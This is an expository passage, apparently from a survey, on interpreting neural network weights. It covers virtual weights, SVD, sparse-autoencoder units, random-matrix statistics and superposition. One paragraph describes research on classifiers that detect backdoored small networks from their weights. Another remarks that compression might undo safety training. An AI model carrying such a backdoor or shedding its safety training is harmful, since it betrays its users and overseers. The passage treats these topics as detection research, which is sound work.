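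Searching for large entries is slow, so the team also used eigenvalues to try to identify copying heads with a single number. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In a table from tokens to tokens, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. A random table has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In one of the models, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which matched what the team saw when they inspected the tables.

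Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token raises its own score. The matrix with rows $(-1,-3)$ and $(2,4)$ has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying on average, not as proof.

With two attention layers, the same products link one head to another. The team used them to explain induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head raises the score of "Lovelace". It depends on a first-layer head that writes, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head's key matrix reads that information, so the head attends to the token after the earlier "Ada" and copies it. The product of the first-layer head's output matrix and the induction head's key matrix links the two heads.

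These tables are exact for the small models without MLP layers, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a large database, in which they can look up any entry and know what it means, but nobody can hold the whole in mind. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, expanded a one-layer transformer, including its MLP layer, from 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Some of the large virtual weights are interference weights, which are useless or harmful.

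In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to the individual parameters of full-sized models. Multiplying an MLP neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every word, and the highest-scoring words are the ones the neuron promotes. A lot of work on MLP layers as memories uses the same projection. For an attention head, the team put the vocabulary on both sides of the matrix, as in the table above, and looked at the highest-scoring pairs of words.

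The projection assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions for words as the two ends of the model. The shared residual stream makes this plausible but does not guarantee it. Dar and colleagues supported the assumption by using the vocabulary to translate a trained classifier's parameters into those of a different model that had not been trained on the task. This gave them a working classifier without further training.

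### Ranked directions in attention heads

A head's table may have billions of entries, but SVD splits the value-output product of a 64-dimensional head into at most 64 pairs of directions, which an analyst can look at one at a time.

In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, Millidge and Black (2022) used SVD to split matrices from GPT-2's attention heads and MLPs, then projected the resulting directions into the vocabulary. Many of the strongest directions gave lists of words with an obvious common theme. Both signs of a direction matter, because reversing a piece's read and write directions together leaves the piece unchanged. One piece can therefore promote one group of words on some inputs and the opposite group on others.

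A list of related words can suggest what a direction represents, but people are good at finding themes in lists. The nearest words can also describe a direction incompletely. If a direction represents a red apple and the vocabulary has only "red" and "apple", the nearest word captures only half of the meaning.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *From Weights to Concepts* with a method called SITH. They apply it to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space, so that a photograph of a dog is close to the words "a dog". CLIP's image half is a transformer whose last matrix maps into the shared space. A direction inside the image half can therefore be compared with phrases, much as a direction in a language model can be compared with words.

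SITH first splits each head's value-output product with SVD and carries the write directions into the shared space. It then describes each direction as a sum of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a public collection of more than 1.3 million concepts. The first phrase is the one closest to the direction. The method then subtracts what that phrase accounts for and looks for the next phrase, scoring each candidate $\gamma$ by

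$$\langle r, \gamma \rangle \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \langle \gamma, s \rangle .$$

The first term measures how well the candidate matches $r$, the part of the direction still unexplained. The second measures the candidate's average similarity to the phrases already in the set $S$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the set more coherent but somewhat less accurate. After each step the method recalculates how much every phrase contributes and allows no negative amounts. It usually stops at five phrases.

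Gentile and colleagues studied the last four of 24 layers, which have 64 heads and 4,096 directions. One direction was described by "pink red", "red telephone" and other phrases about red. Another combined "two girls", "doublepack", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so it seems to represent things that come in twos. Some heads also have a theme. In one head of the last layer, the five strongest pairs all connect colours, including one pair that reads orange and writes purple. Another head in that layer deals with materials, including steel, paper and glass.

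The best evidence that the descriptions mean something comes from editing the model. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as a water bird on land, and CLIP often classifies the bird by its surroundings. The team had a language model read the five phrases for each direction and pick out those related to backgrounds or locations. They then set the strengths of those directions to zero, without any retraining:

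| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of directions removed at random | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed, using an earlier activation-based method | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Directions removed using SITH | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The phrases predicted which parts of the matrices made the model rely on backgrounds, and removing those parts had the expected effect. Removing parts at random didn't help, so the gain depends on which directions are removed. But removing whole heads already gave most of the gain.

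Other edits did much less. Strengthening directions relevant to a task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1 percentage point on three sets of images. Another attempt aimed to make CLIP return safe captions when someone searched with an unsafe image. It raised the success rate only from 38.9% to 40.4%, compared with 62.3% for a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained for this purpose.

Gentile and colleagues describe SITH as data-free, which is nearly true, but it uses an average over a large set of images to correct for the slightly different regions that images and captions occupy in CLIP's space. The descriptions are also incomplete, since even a sum of 50 phrases doesn't fully match every direction. The match gets worse in earlier layers, possibly because the last matrix fits those layers less well.

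### Units with a dictionary entry

SVD finds at most one pair of directions for each dimension of an attention head. Transcoders and sparse autoencoders provide many more pairs, one for each unit. Training them requires activations, but an analyst can then compare their units with the vocabulary using weights alone.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues built WeightLens, a method for transcoders. It first multiplies a unit's read direction by the embedding matrix and its write direction by the unembedding matrix. This gives each token two scores, one for how strongly it might activate the unit and one for how strongly the unit promotes it. WeightLens counts only scores at least four standard deviations above the average.

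Next, the method finds units in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one and adds their tokens to the candidates. This can provide a description for a unit deep in the model even if the unit's own direction matches no word. Finally, the method runs the network on the candidate tokens and keeps those that activate the unit.

In GPT-2 Small, 58.8% of units ended up with a confirmed description, compared with 32.7% in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was high in early layers and fell in the middle layers. It partly recovered in later layers, with units that link a word to a common continuation, such as "apologize" to "for".

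Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens's descriptions with ones that a language model wrote after seeing texts that activate each unit. The WeightLens descriptions were at least as clear, and they better predicted what would activate the unit. But they more often left out other things the unit responded to, which suggests that the weights revealed only part of its role. Where WeightLens found nothing, the descriptions from activating texts were usually poor, so those units may be hard to describe by any method.

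In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) asked how many units have a clear link to words. They projected each unit's write direction into the vocabulary and took the ten highest-scoring tokens. They counted the link as clear if those tokens had similar spellings, if the model's own embeddings placed them close together, and if a few tokens scored much higher than the rest. One unit in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "chilled", "ice" and "frozen". Another promotes "your" in several languages.

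In Gemma-2, 24.0% of the units passed in the model with 2 billion parameters and 25.6% in the one with 9 billion. The exact share isn't very informative, because stricter cut-offs would make it smaller. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half the units in that layer pass each test by construction.

The pattern across layers is more informative, because it stayed nearly the same when the team moved the cut-offs. In Gemma-2 the share is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B it starts near zero and passes 50% in the last layer. When Liu and Deng used the read directions and the embedding matrix instead, Llama's curve reversed, with a very high share in early layers and a negligible one after the first third. So units mostly recognise incoming words in early layers and mostly predict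 the words that come next in late ones. Gemma uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which explains why its two measurements look alike.

Liu and Deng then removed units while the model was running to test the predictions. Each test compared a unit that had passed with one that hadn't, matched for size and active at the same place in the text. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the unit that had passed changed the score of its top word more. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the other unit. For units of this kind, the weights predict an effect on the output. The tests used only the text that activates each unit most strongly, so they don't show how much the unit matters in ordinary use.

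### A network that adds with sines and cosines

All of these methods explain pieces of a network, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered a complete algorithm in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On that clock, 100 plus 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 past a full turn. The network wasn't told how to do the addition, and it learned a method that a person would be unlikely to choose.

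The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$. The attention and MLP layers combine these using the school identities for adding angles:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b),$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) + \cos(w_k a)\sin(w_k b).$$

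For every possible answer $c$, the output matrices then compute

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

This is largest, at exactly 1, when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

One frequency isn't enough to pick the answer reliably. With $k = 14$, the correct answer to $100+50$, which is 37, gets 1, but the wrong answer 45 gets 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Only the correct answer scores high at all five, so if we add the cosines with equal weight, 37 gets 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

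Nanda and colleagues read the first and last steps of this algorithm from the weights. The embedding matrix, which has a row of numbers for each input, looks like noise. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies, and found that a few of the 56 possible frequencies accounted for nearly all of the matrix's magnitude. For the last step, they multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding to get a single matrix that maps neurons to answers. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, were enough to approximate it well.

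The evidence for the middle step came from activations. The identities require multiplying values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$, which no single weight matrix can do. The attention pattern and the ReLU neurons do it approximately. The team ran the network on pairs of inputs and found that most neurons' activations closely followed products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. When they then removed frequencies from the running network, removing any of the five made its answers much worse, while removing the others did no harm.

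This is some of the strongest evidence that weights can reveal an algorithm, because the account covers every step and predicts what will break the network. The task made this possible because it has only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so the team could check them all, and because the structure of modular addition makes sines and cosines a natural guess. Without that guess, the embedding matrix would still look like noise, and nobody has an equivalent guess for most of what a language model does.

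### Context, nonlinear steps and directions without words

Turner and colleagues describe a transcoder unit whose weights are misleading because the unit depends on context. It becomes strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in blocks of computer code. Its largest positive virtual weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks position. But information about position also reaches the unit through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, so their sum is roughly constant.

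The unit's direct weight from the line-break token is small, and its weights from other blank characters are strongly negative. Attention to earlier pieces of code activates the unit, and the direct weights mainly stop it from responding to the wrong blank characters. Turner and colleagues could work this out only after measuring which weights affected the model's output on real text.

A nonlinear step can mislead in a simpler way. An MLP neuron might add 1 if the word "hot" is present and 1 if "dog" is present, subtract 1, and then apply ReLU. It outputs 0 with either word alone and 1 with both. If we multiplied the matrices on either side of the neuron, each word would appear to have an effect by itself, but the neuron detects only the combination. Attention has a similar problem. A head divides a fixed total of attention among positions according to their scores, so a large score has little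 effect if another position has a larger one.

Some directions have no meaning in terms of words. Liu and Deng tested whether such directions influence attention by multiplying each unit's write direction by the query and key matrices of the next attention layer. This identified units that should strongly affect where a head attends, whether or not they promote any recognisable word. Removing one of these units typically changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable unit if it acted through the query, and at least 9 times as much if it acted through the key. In Gemma-2, units without a clear link to words tended to influence attention more than units with one. A search for readable words would therefore miss many of the units that direct how information moves through those models.

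## What do the statistics of a weight matrix tell us?

Analysts can study the statistics of a weight matrix without knowing what each direction means, which they would need to know to read it direction by direction. Physicists can't follow every particle in a heavy atomic nucleus, so they model its energy levels with large random matrices. Researchers have used the same mathematics to study how a trained weight matrix differs from one filled with random numbers.

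### What chance alone produces

Training usually starts from random weights, so a random matrix is a natural baseline. Let $W$ have $N$ rows and $M$ columns, with $N \ge M$, and let its entries be independent, with average zero and variance $s^2$. The eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$ are the squared singular values of $W$ divided by $N$. Their average is about $s^2$, but chance spreads them out. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the limits of this spread for a large matrix:

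$$s^2\left(1-\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2 \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; s^2\left(1+\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2 .$$

If $N = 4000$, $M = 1000$ and $s = 1$, the square root of 1000/4000 is 0.5, so the eigenvalues lie between $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and $1.5^2 = 2.25$. An eigenvalue of 6 or 0.05 after training would be a clear sign of learned structure. For a square matrix, the lower edge is zero, so no eigenvalue can fall below it.

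The absence of outliers is weaker evidence. Suppose training adds a single rank-one piece to this random matrix. Random matrix theory shows that the piece produces an outlier only if its strength exceeds $s\,(NM)^{1/4}$, which is about 45 here. The random matrix alone has singular values up to 95. A piece of strength 30 could be useful to the network and still leave every eigenvalue within the range expected from a random matrix.

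### Where transformers depart from chance

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared this law with the matrices of three language models: BERT, Pythia with 410 million parameters and Llama with 8 billion. In all three, the query matrices had large outliers, while the output matrices of the attention heads stayed close to the prediction for a random matrix. In Pythia, a value matrix near the end of the network had many more large singular values than one near the start.

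To check whether the outliers reflect learning, the team ran text through the models and found the directions along which each layer's inputs vary most. The outliers' read directions often closely matched one of these, while read directions from inside the random range mostly didn't.

The team then removed singular values, a tenth at a time, from every matrix of one type and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth worsened predictions the most, as expected. But in Pythia's MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth worsened them more than removing a tenth from the middle. These matrices aren't square, so all their singular values are well above zero before training. Training can therefore store information by shrinking a singular value, which makes the network less sensitive to the corresponding direction.

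Some earlier studies found small singular values essential, while others improved models by removing them. Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to when the values are removed. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They suggest that compressing a model after safety training could undo that training in the same way, though they didn't test this.

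An analyst who keeps only the strongest components of an SVD may therefore discard something the model needs. Even a matrix that looks entirely random can matter. In another experiment, Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers of a small image classifier at their random starting values and trained the rest. It reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% for a fully trained version. They then removed singular values from those two layers in both networks until 80% of their total was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with random layers fell to chance because its later layers had learned to use the random layers' output.

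### A power law in the tail

In many trained networks, the largest eigenvalues form a long tail that merges into the rest, rather than standing apart as a few outliers. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney built the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization on this pattern in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The theory describes several phases that a weight matrix can be in. In an early phase, a few large eigenvalues stick out of a random bulk. In the last of the five main phases, the Marchenko-Pastur law no longer fits, and no eigenvalue cutoff separates signal from noise.

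The theory describes the tail by a power law,

$$\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha},$$

where $\rho(\lambda)$ is the density of eigenvalues near $\lambda$. If $\alpha$ is 2, doubling $\lambda$ makes eigenvalues 4 times rarer. If $\alpha$ is 4, it makes them 16 times rarer. A small $\alpha$ therefore means a heavy tail, which Martin and Mahoney interpret as a sign that the layer has captured correlations in the data at many scales. They predict that models with smaller exponents will perform better.

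To estimate $\alpha$, software has to decide where the tail begins. It tries different starting points $\lambda_{\min}$ and keeps the one for which the fitted curve comes closest to the data. For a tail of $n$ eigenvalues with no upper cut-off, the standard estimate is

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})} .$$

If the tail consists of the eigenvalues 2, 3, 4 and 8, the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest add up to 2.48 and $\alpha$ is 2.6. Replacing the 8 with 16 lowers $\alpha$ to 2.3. Keeping the 8 but starting the tail at 3 instead of 2 raises it to 3.4. Real matrices have many more eigenvalues, which makes the estimate steadier, but it still depends on where the tail starts.

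*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports fits to nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 network designs. The exponent was between 2 and 4 for 70–80% of them and below 2 for another 10–20%.

### Does the exponent measure quality?

If $\alpha$ tracks quality, a buyer could judge a model from its file without any test data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested this on hundreds of published models. Their main measure, weighted alpha, multiplies each layer's $\alpha$ by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results. They compared it with simpler measures, such as the average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue alone. The table shows how much of the variation in reported test error each measure explained in four series of image classifiers, where 1 would be a perfect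 fit:

| Series | Models | Largest eigenvalue only | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet, larger collection | 19 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Both measures work well within a series, and weighted alpha has a clear advantage only in the largest series. Models in a series mostly differ in depth, so many quantities would rise or fall with their accuracy. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing very different designs. Their broader summary covers 108 of more than 400 models. It excludes every architecture where the relationship with test error went in the wrong direction, which makes the method look more reliable than it is.

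OpenAI's first GPT and GPT2-small are language models with the same number of layers, but GPT was trained on poorer data. Some of GPT's layers had exponents as high as 12, while all of GPT2-small's were at or below 6, so the plain average of $\alpha$ identified the worse model. Weighted alpha ranked the two models in the wrong order, with 7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for GPT2-small, because some of GPT's layers had unusually small eigenvalues. Martin and colleagues conclude that the plain average is better for finding badly trained models and the weighted one for ranking good ones. That is plausible, but someone with an unfamiliar model doesn't know in advance whether it was trained well. Among the larger GPT-2 models, the plain average hardly changed with size (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81).

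Later work has tried to explain why the exponent should matter. *SETOL* (2025) treats 2 as a critical value, below which further learning in a layer would be much harder. Its stated reason is that an ideal power law has infinite variance below 2. For the density above, however, the variance is already infinite below 3, and the average becomes infinite at 2. The theory also assumes that the parts of a matrix that help a model generalise lie in the tail of large eigenvalues. The small singular values in fine-tuned BERT are evidence that this does not hold everywhere.

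Even supporters of the method find exceptions. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses $\alpha$ to detect when a network loses its ability to generalise late in training. It cautions that an exponent near or below 2 can accompany poor performance, and that some very well-trained models have layers with exponents far above 2.

*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) notes that a heavy tail can come from correlations between weights or from a few very large individual weights, and shows that the randomness of training can produce the large weights. Randomly shuffling a matrix's entries would help separate the two causes, since it destroys the correlations but keeps the large weights. Training settings such as batch size, the number of examples used for each update, affect both the tail and the accuracy. So two models may differ in $\alpha$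 because of their settings, even if the exponent gives no further information about what they learned.

The power-law fits are open to doubt. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) compared power laws with other curves for 145 sets of eigenvalues from GPT2-Large. It could not distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, in any of the 145. It found evidence for a power law over an exponential, which has no heavy tail, in only 14. Some layers also have very few eigenvalues. A common rule of thumb is to fit at least 50 points, but the final layer of one network in the study had only 10 eigenvalues. If the power law is wrong, the exponent can still be a useful summary of how steep the tail is, but arguments about a critical value at 2 become much weaker.

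A deeper problem is that two networks can behave identically but have different exponents. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's output stays the same. But a matrix with rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ becomes one with rows $(10,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and its squared singular values change from 1 and 1 to 100 and 1. An attention head allows even more freedom, because its output matrix can cancel any stretch of its value matrix. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* gives this lack of invariance as its central objection.

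The objection doesn't rule out a real correlation among models trained in the ordinary way, because ordinary training doesn't rescale neurons at random. But a seller could rescale them to improve a model's score without improving the model. It is therefore reasonable to use the exponent to choose which layers to examine more closely, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model.

### Networks that read other networks

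Researchers can also let a learning algorithm find the useful statistics. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 tiny image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights, on four sets of images. They varied settings such as the learning rate. They then used half the networks, with their measured accuracies, to train a predictor of accuracy, and tested it on the other half.

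The best predictor, built from decision trees, used only 56 numbers per network. These were the average, variance and five percentiles of the weights in each of the four layers, and the same statistics for the biases. On networks trained to classify small greyscale photographs, it explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy. Given all 4,970 weights instead, it explained 97.0%, probably because the summaries were easier to learn from. Given only the training settings, it explained 93.4%. The training settings alone could therefore predict most of the variation that the weights explained.

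Unterthiner and colleagues looked for a simple rule behind the predictions and noticed that accurate networks often had a wide range of biases in their first and last layers. Among networks trained with two of the standard algorithms, the largest bias in the last layer perfectly separated the accurate networks from those near chance. All biases started at zero, so this measure may mainly reflect whether the network had begun to learn.

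Predictions were less accurate for unfamiliar networks. Unterthiner and colleagues scored the predictor on how often it put two networks in the right order, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect. It scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on networks trained on the same images as the ones it had learned from, and between 0.60 and 0.80 on networks trained on different images. For much larger ResNets it scored between 0.28 and 0.59, meaning it ordered about 64% to 80% of pairs correctly. Its predictions for these ResNets matched their accuracy on the training images slightly better than their accuracy on new ones.

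Classifiers can also learn to recognise properties other than accuracy. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used the home computers of more than 2,200 volunteers to train small networks that imitate simple machines. Half the networks in one collection had a backdoor that inverted their next three outputs after a particular sequence of three commands. Clemens trained six standard classifiers to identify the backdoored networks from their 4,364 weights. The best was right 99% or 100% of the time for three of the machines, but only 71% for a fourth and 55% for a fifth, barely better than guessing. Nobody has explained the failures. The classifiers also had 800 examples of each kind to learn from, which an auditor with one suspicious model would not have.

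Reading larger networks is harder partly because their neurons have no fixed order. A layer of 16 neurons can be rearranged in about 21 trillion ways without changing what the network does, if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A reader that treats the matrix as an ordinary table has to learn that all these versions are equivalent. Many recent methods build in this equivalence.

*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) tests how much that helps in the related task of generating weights for new networks, using generators trained on collections of 100 to 50,000 small networks. With small collections, the generators that ignored the symmetry produced accurate networks, but these were near copies of training networks. Making those generators five times larger didn't close the gap with one that respected the symmetry. A high score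 from a system trained on weights may therefore reflect memorized examples rather than general patterns, especially when the system was trained on few networks.

Researchers now treat weights as a kind of data, like images or text. In *WeightCLIP*, for example, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) work on aligning models with datasets. This could help identify the data a model learned from, but it doesn't explain how the model uses what it learned.

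### Do networks share a few directions?

Statistics can also describe a collection of models. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,200 models and concluded that networks with the same architecture store much of what they learn along a small set of shared directions. The collection included about 500 image transformers, 177 GPT-2 models, 50 Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. A LoRA adapter is a small, low-rank change that fine-tuning adds to an existing model.

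The method works on one layer at a time. It takes that layer's matrix from every model, subtracts the average $\mu$, and applies SVD to all the results together. The strongest directions become the columns of a shared matrix $U$. In the simplest version, each model's matrix $W_m$ is then replaced by

$$\widehat{W}_m = \mu + U\,U^\top (W_m - \mu),$$

which keeps only the part of its difference from the average that lies along the shared directions. If the model still works, those directions contain most of what it needs.

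Kaushik and colleagues used 16 shared directions to rebuild five image transformers that had played no part in finding those directions. Average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. For nine language tasks left out of the Mistral analysis, the original adapters scored 73.7 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Adapters rebuilt from 50 other models scored 55.8, and those rebuilt from 450 scored 72.3. As a control, the team used the directions left after removing the strongest ones, and performance was much worse.

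This is good evidence that fine-tuning changes a model in fewer ways than its number of parameters suggests, and it could save a lot of storage. But Kaushik and colleagues also claim that the shared directions appear regardless of how a network was initialised, and their largest collections can't establish that. All the Mistral adapters modify the same base model, and the Llama models are fine-tuned too. Models with a common starting point have their neurons in the same order and use the same coordinates. Dozens of the GPT-2 models come from a single series by one Hugging Face account.

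The more relevant tests used networks trained separately from scratch. After projection, the accuracy of nine ResNet-50 image classifiers fell from 81.0% to 77.9%, and twenty image generators and twenty models of 3D shapes kept most of their quality. These results are more surprising, but the collections are small. The ResNets also process images through small local filters, which tend to become similar edge detectors whatever the images show. The study includes no such test of large language models trained from scratch. Kaushik and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, more models give a better estimate of the shared directions, but they don't prove that a small shared set exists.

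*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a shared subspace would exist in raw weights. It finds that small transformers trained from different random starts learn features that match only after a rotation, and predicts that activations will look universal once aligned while weights will look different. Such a rotation keeps each matrix's singular values but changes the directions the matrix reads from or writes to, so two models could do the same thing without sharing a subspace. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating weights as a type of data for generative AI, calls the evidence for shared subspaces preliminary. To test whether they exist, someone would need to train many transformers from separate random starts and compare them before and after alignment.

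### Identical statistics, different behaviour

Nearly all the measures based on random matrix theory use only singular values and ignore the directions attached to them. The earlier toy attention head shows what this leaves out. Its value-output product linked "Rome" to "Italy" and "Oslo" to "Norway". Compare it with a second head:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

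Both have singular values of 3 and 2, so every measure computed from singular values, including exponents and outlier counts, is the same for both. But the second head wrongly raises the score of "Norway" when it reads "Rome" and the score of "Italy" when it reads "Oslo", and these measures can't detect that error.

A classifier that reads all the weights isn't limited in this way, but its output is usually just a label or a score. The one that detected Clemens's backdoored networks didn't identify the three commands that would trigger them. Kaushik and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they can't yet interpret most of their shared directions.

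Statistics mainly help an analyst decide where to look. They can reveal a layer that training has barely changed, a model whose training went wrong, or a matrix with unusually strong directions.

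## Are the weights too tangled to read?

A weight matrix can be hard to read for two reasons. Some of its numbers are arbitrary, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. A network also seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions, so one weight may affect many concepts. Researchers have a good remedy for the first problem, but they disagree about how serious the second is.

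### Different weights, same behaviour

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's behaviour the same. The simplest is reordering the neurons in a layer. Each neuron keeps its own weights, so a single network is no harder to read, but neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in another.

Attention heads cause more trouble. A head uses its query and key matrices only to compute a score, so a change to one can cancel a change to the other. Let $M$ be any matrix that has an inverse, meaning that another matrix can undo its effect. Then

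$$(M W_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

For example, these two heads behave identically:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In both cases $W_Q^\top W_K$ has rows $(2,1)$ and $(0,3)$, so any given pair of tokens gets the same score either way. The zero in the first key matrix looks like a missing connection, but the same entry in the second is −2. In a head with 64 dimensions, $M$ has 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of them leaves the scores unchanged. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way.

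Analysts can solve this by reading the products, which these changes do not affect. Many recent models complicate this slightly by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. The rotation rules out most choices of $M$, but it also makes the query-key product depend on the distance between the two tokens, so there is a separate table to read for each distance.

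### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French. If every feature needed its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, a residual stream with 1,000 entries could hold at most 1,000 features, which seems too few. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out that a network needs many smaller concepts, such as a dog's face, just to represent dogs correctly. Superposition would let a network fit in more features by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular.

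Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{French} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{code} = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \text{poetry} = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To get the overlap of two directions, we multiply them entry by entry and add the products. For code and poetry this gives $\tfrac14 - \tfrac34 = -\tfrac12$, and the other two pairs also give $-\tfrac12$. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the current vector points along that feature's direction:

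| Features in the text | Reading for French | Reading for code | Reading for poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and code | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is present, a ReLU removes the negative readings and the result is perfect. If two are present, each comes through at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, about 3% of texts contain at least one feature but only 0.03% contain two or more, so the network can represent a third feature with few errors.

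Real models have many more dimensions, so the overlaps can be much smaller. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.06 in 256 dimensions and by 0.01 in 10,000.

Neurons can become crowded in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how researchers first looked for one neuron per concept, then came to think that combinations of neurons represent concepts. Neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 together mean "chair". Neuron 1 is then polysemantic, and a weight attached to it affects both concepts.

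This crowding isn't inevitable. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) presents a theory in which each input is a mixture of a few distinct causes and neurons can't have negative activations. Under those assumptions, the best code gives each cause its own neuron if there are enough neurons, and spreads each cause over several if there are too few. So whether neurons are readable may depend on whether the network has enough of them for the concepts it needs.

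### A strong connection that only does harm

Superposition also affects the connections between features. Suppose a later neuron reads the French direction above with a strength of 4. Multiplying the matrices gives virtual weights of 4 from French, −2 from code and −2 from poetry. The two negative weights exist only because the directions overlap, and they are called interference weights if they do nothing useful.

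Interference weights can be among the largest in a table. If we compare one direction with 4,096 random ones in 256 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.06, but the largest is usually above 0.2. An analyst who sorts the connections by size will therefore see the largest chance overlaps near the top.

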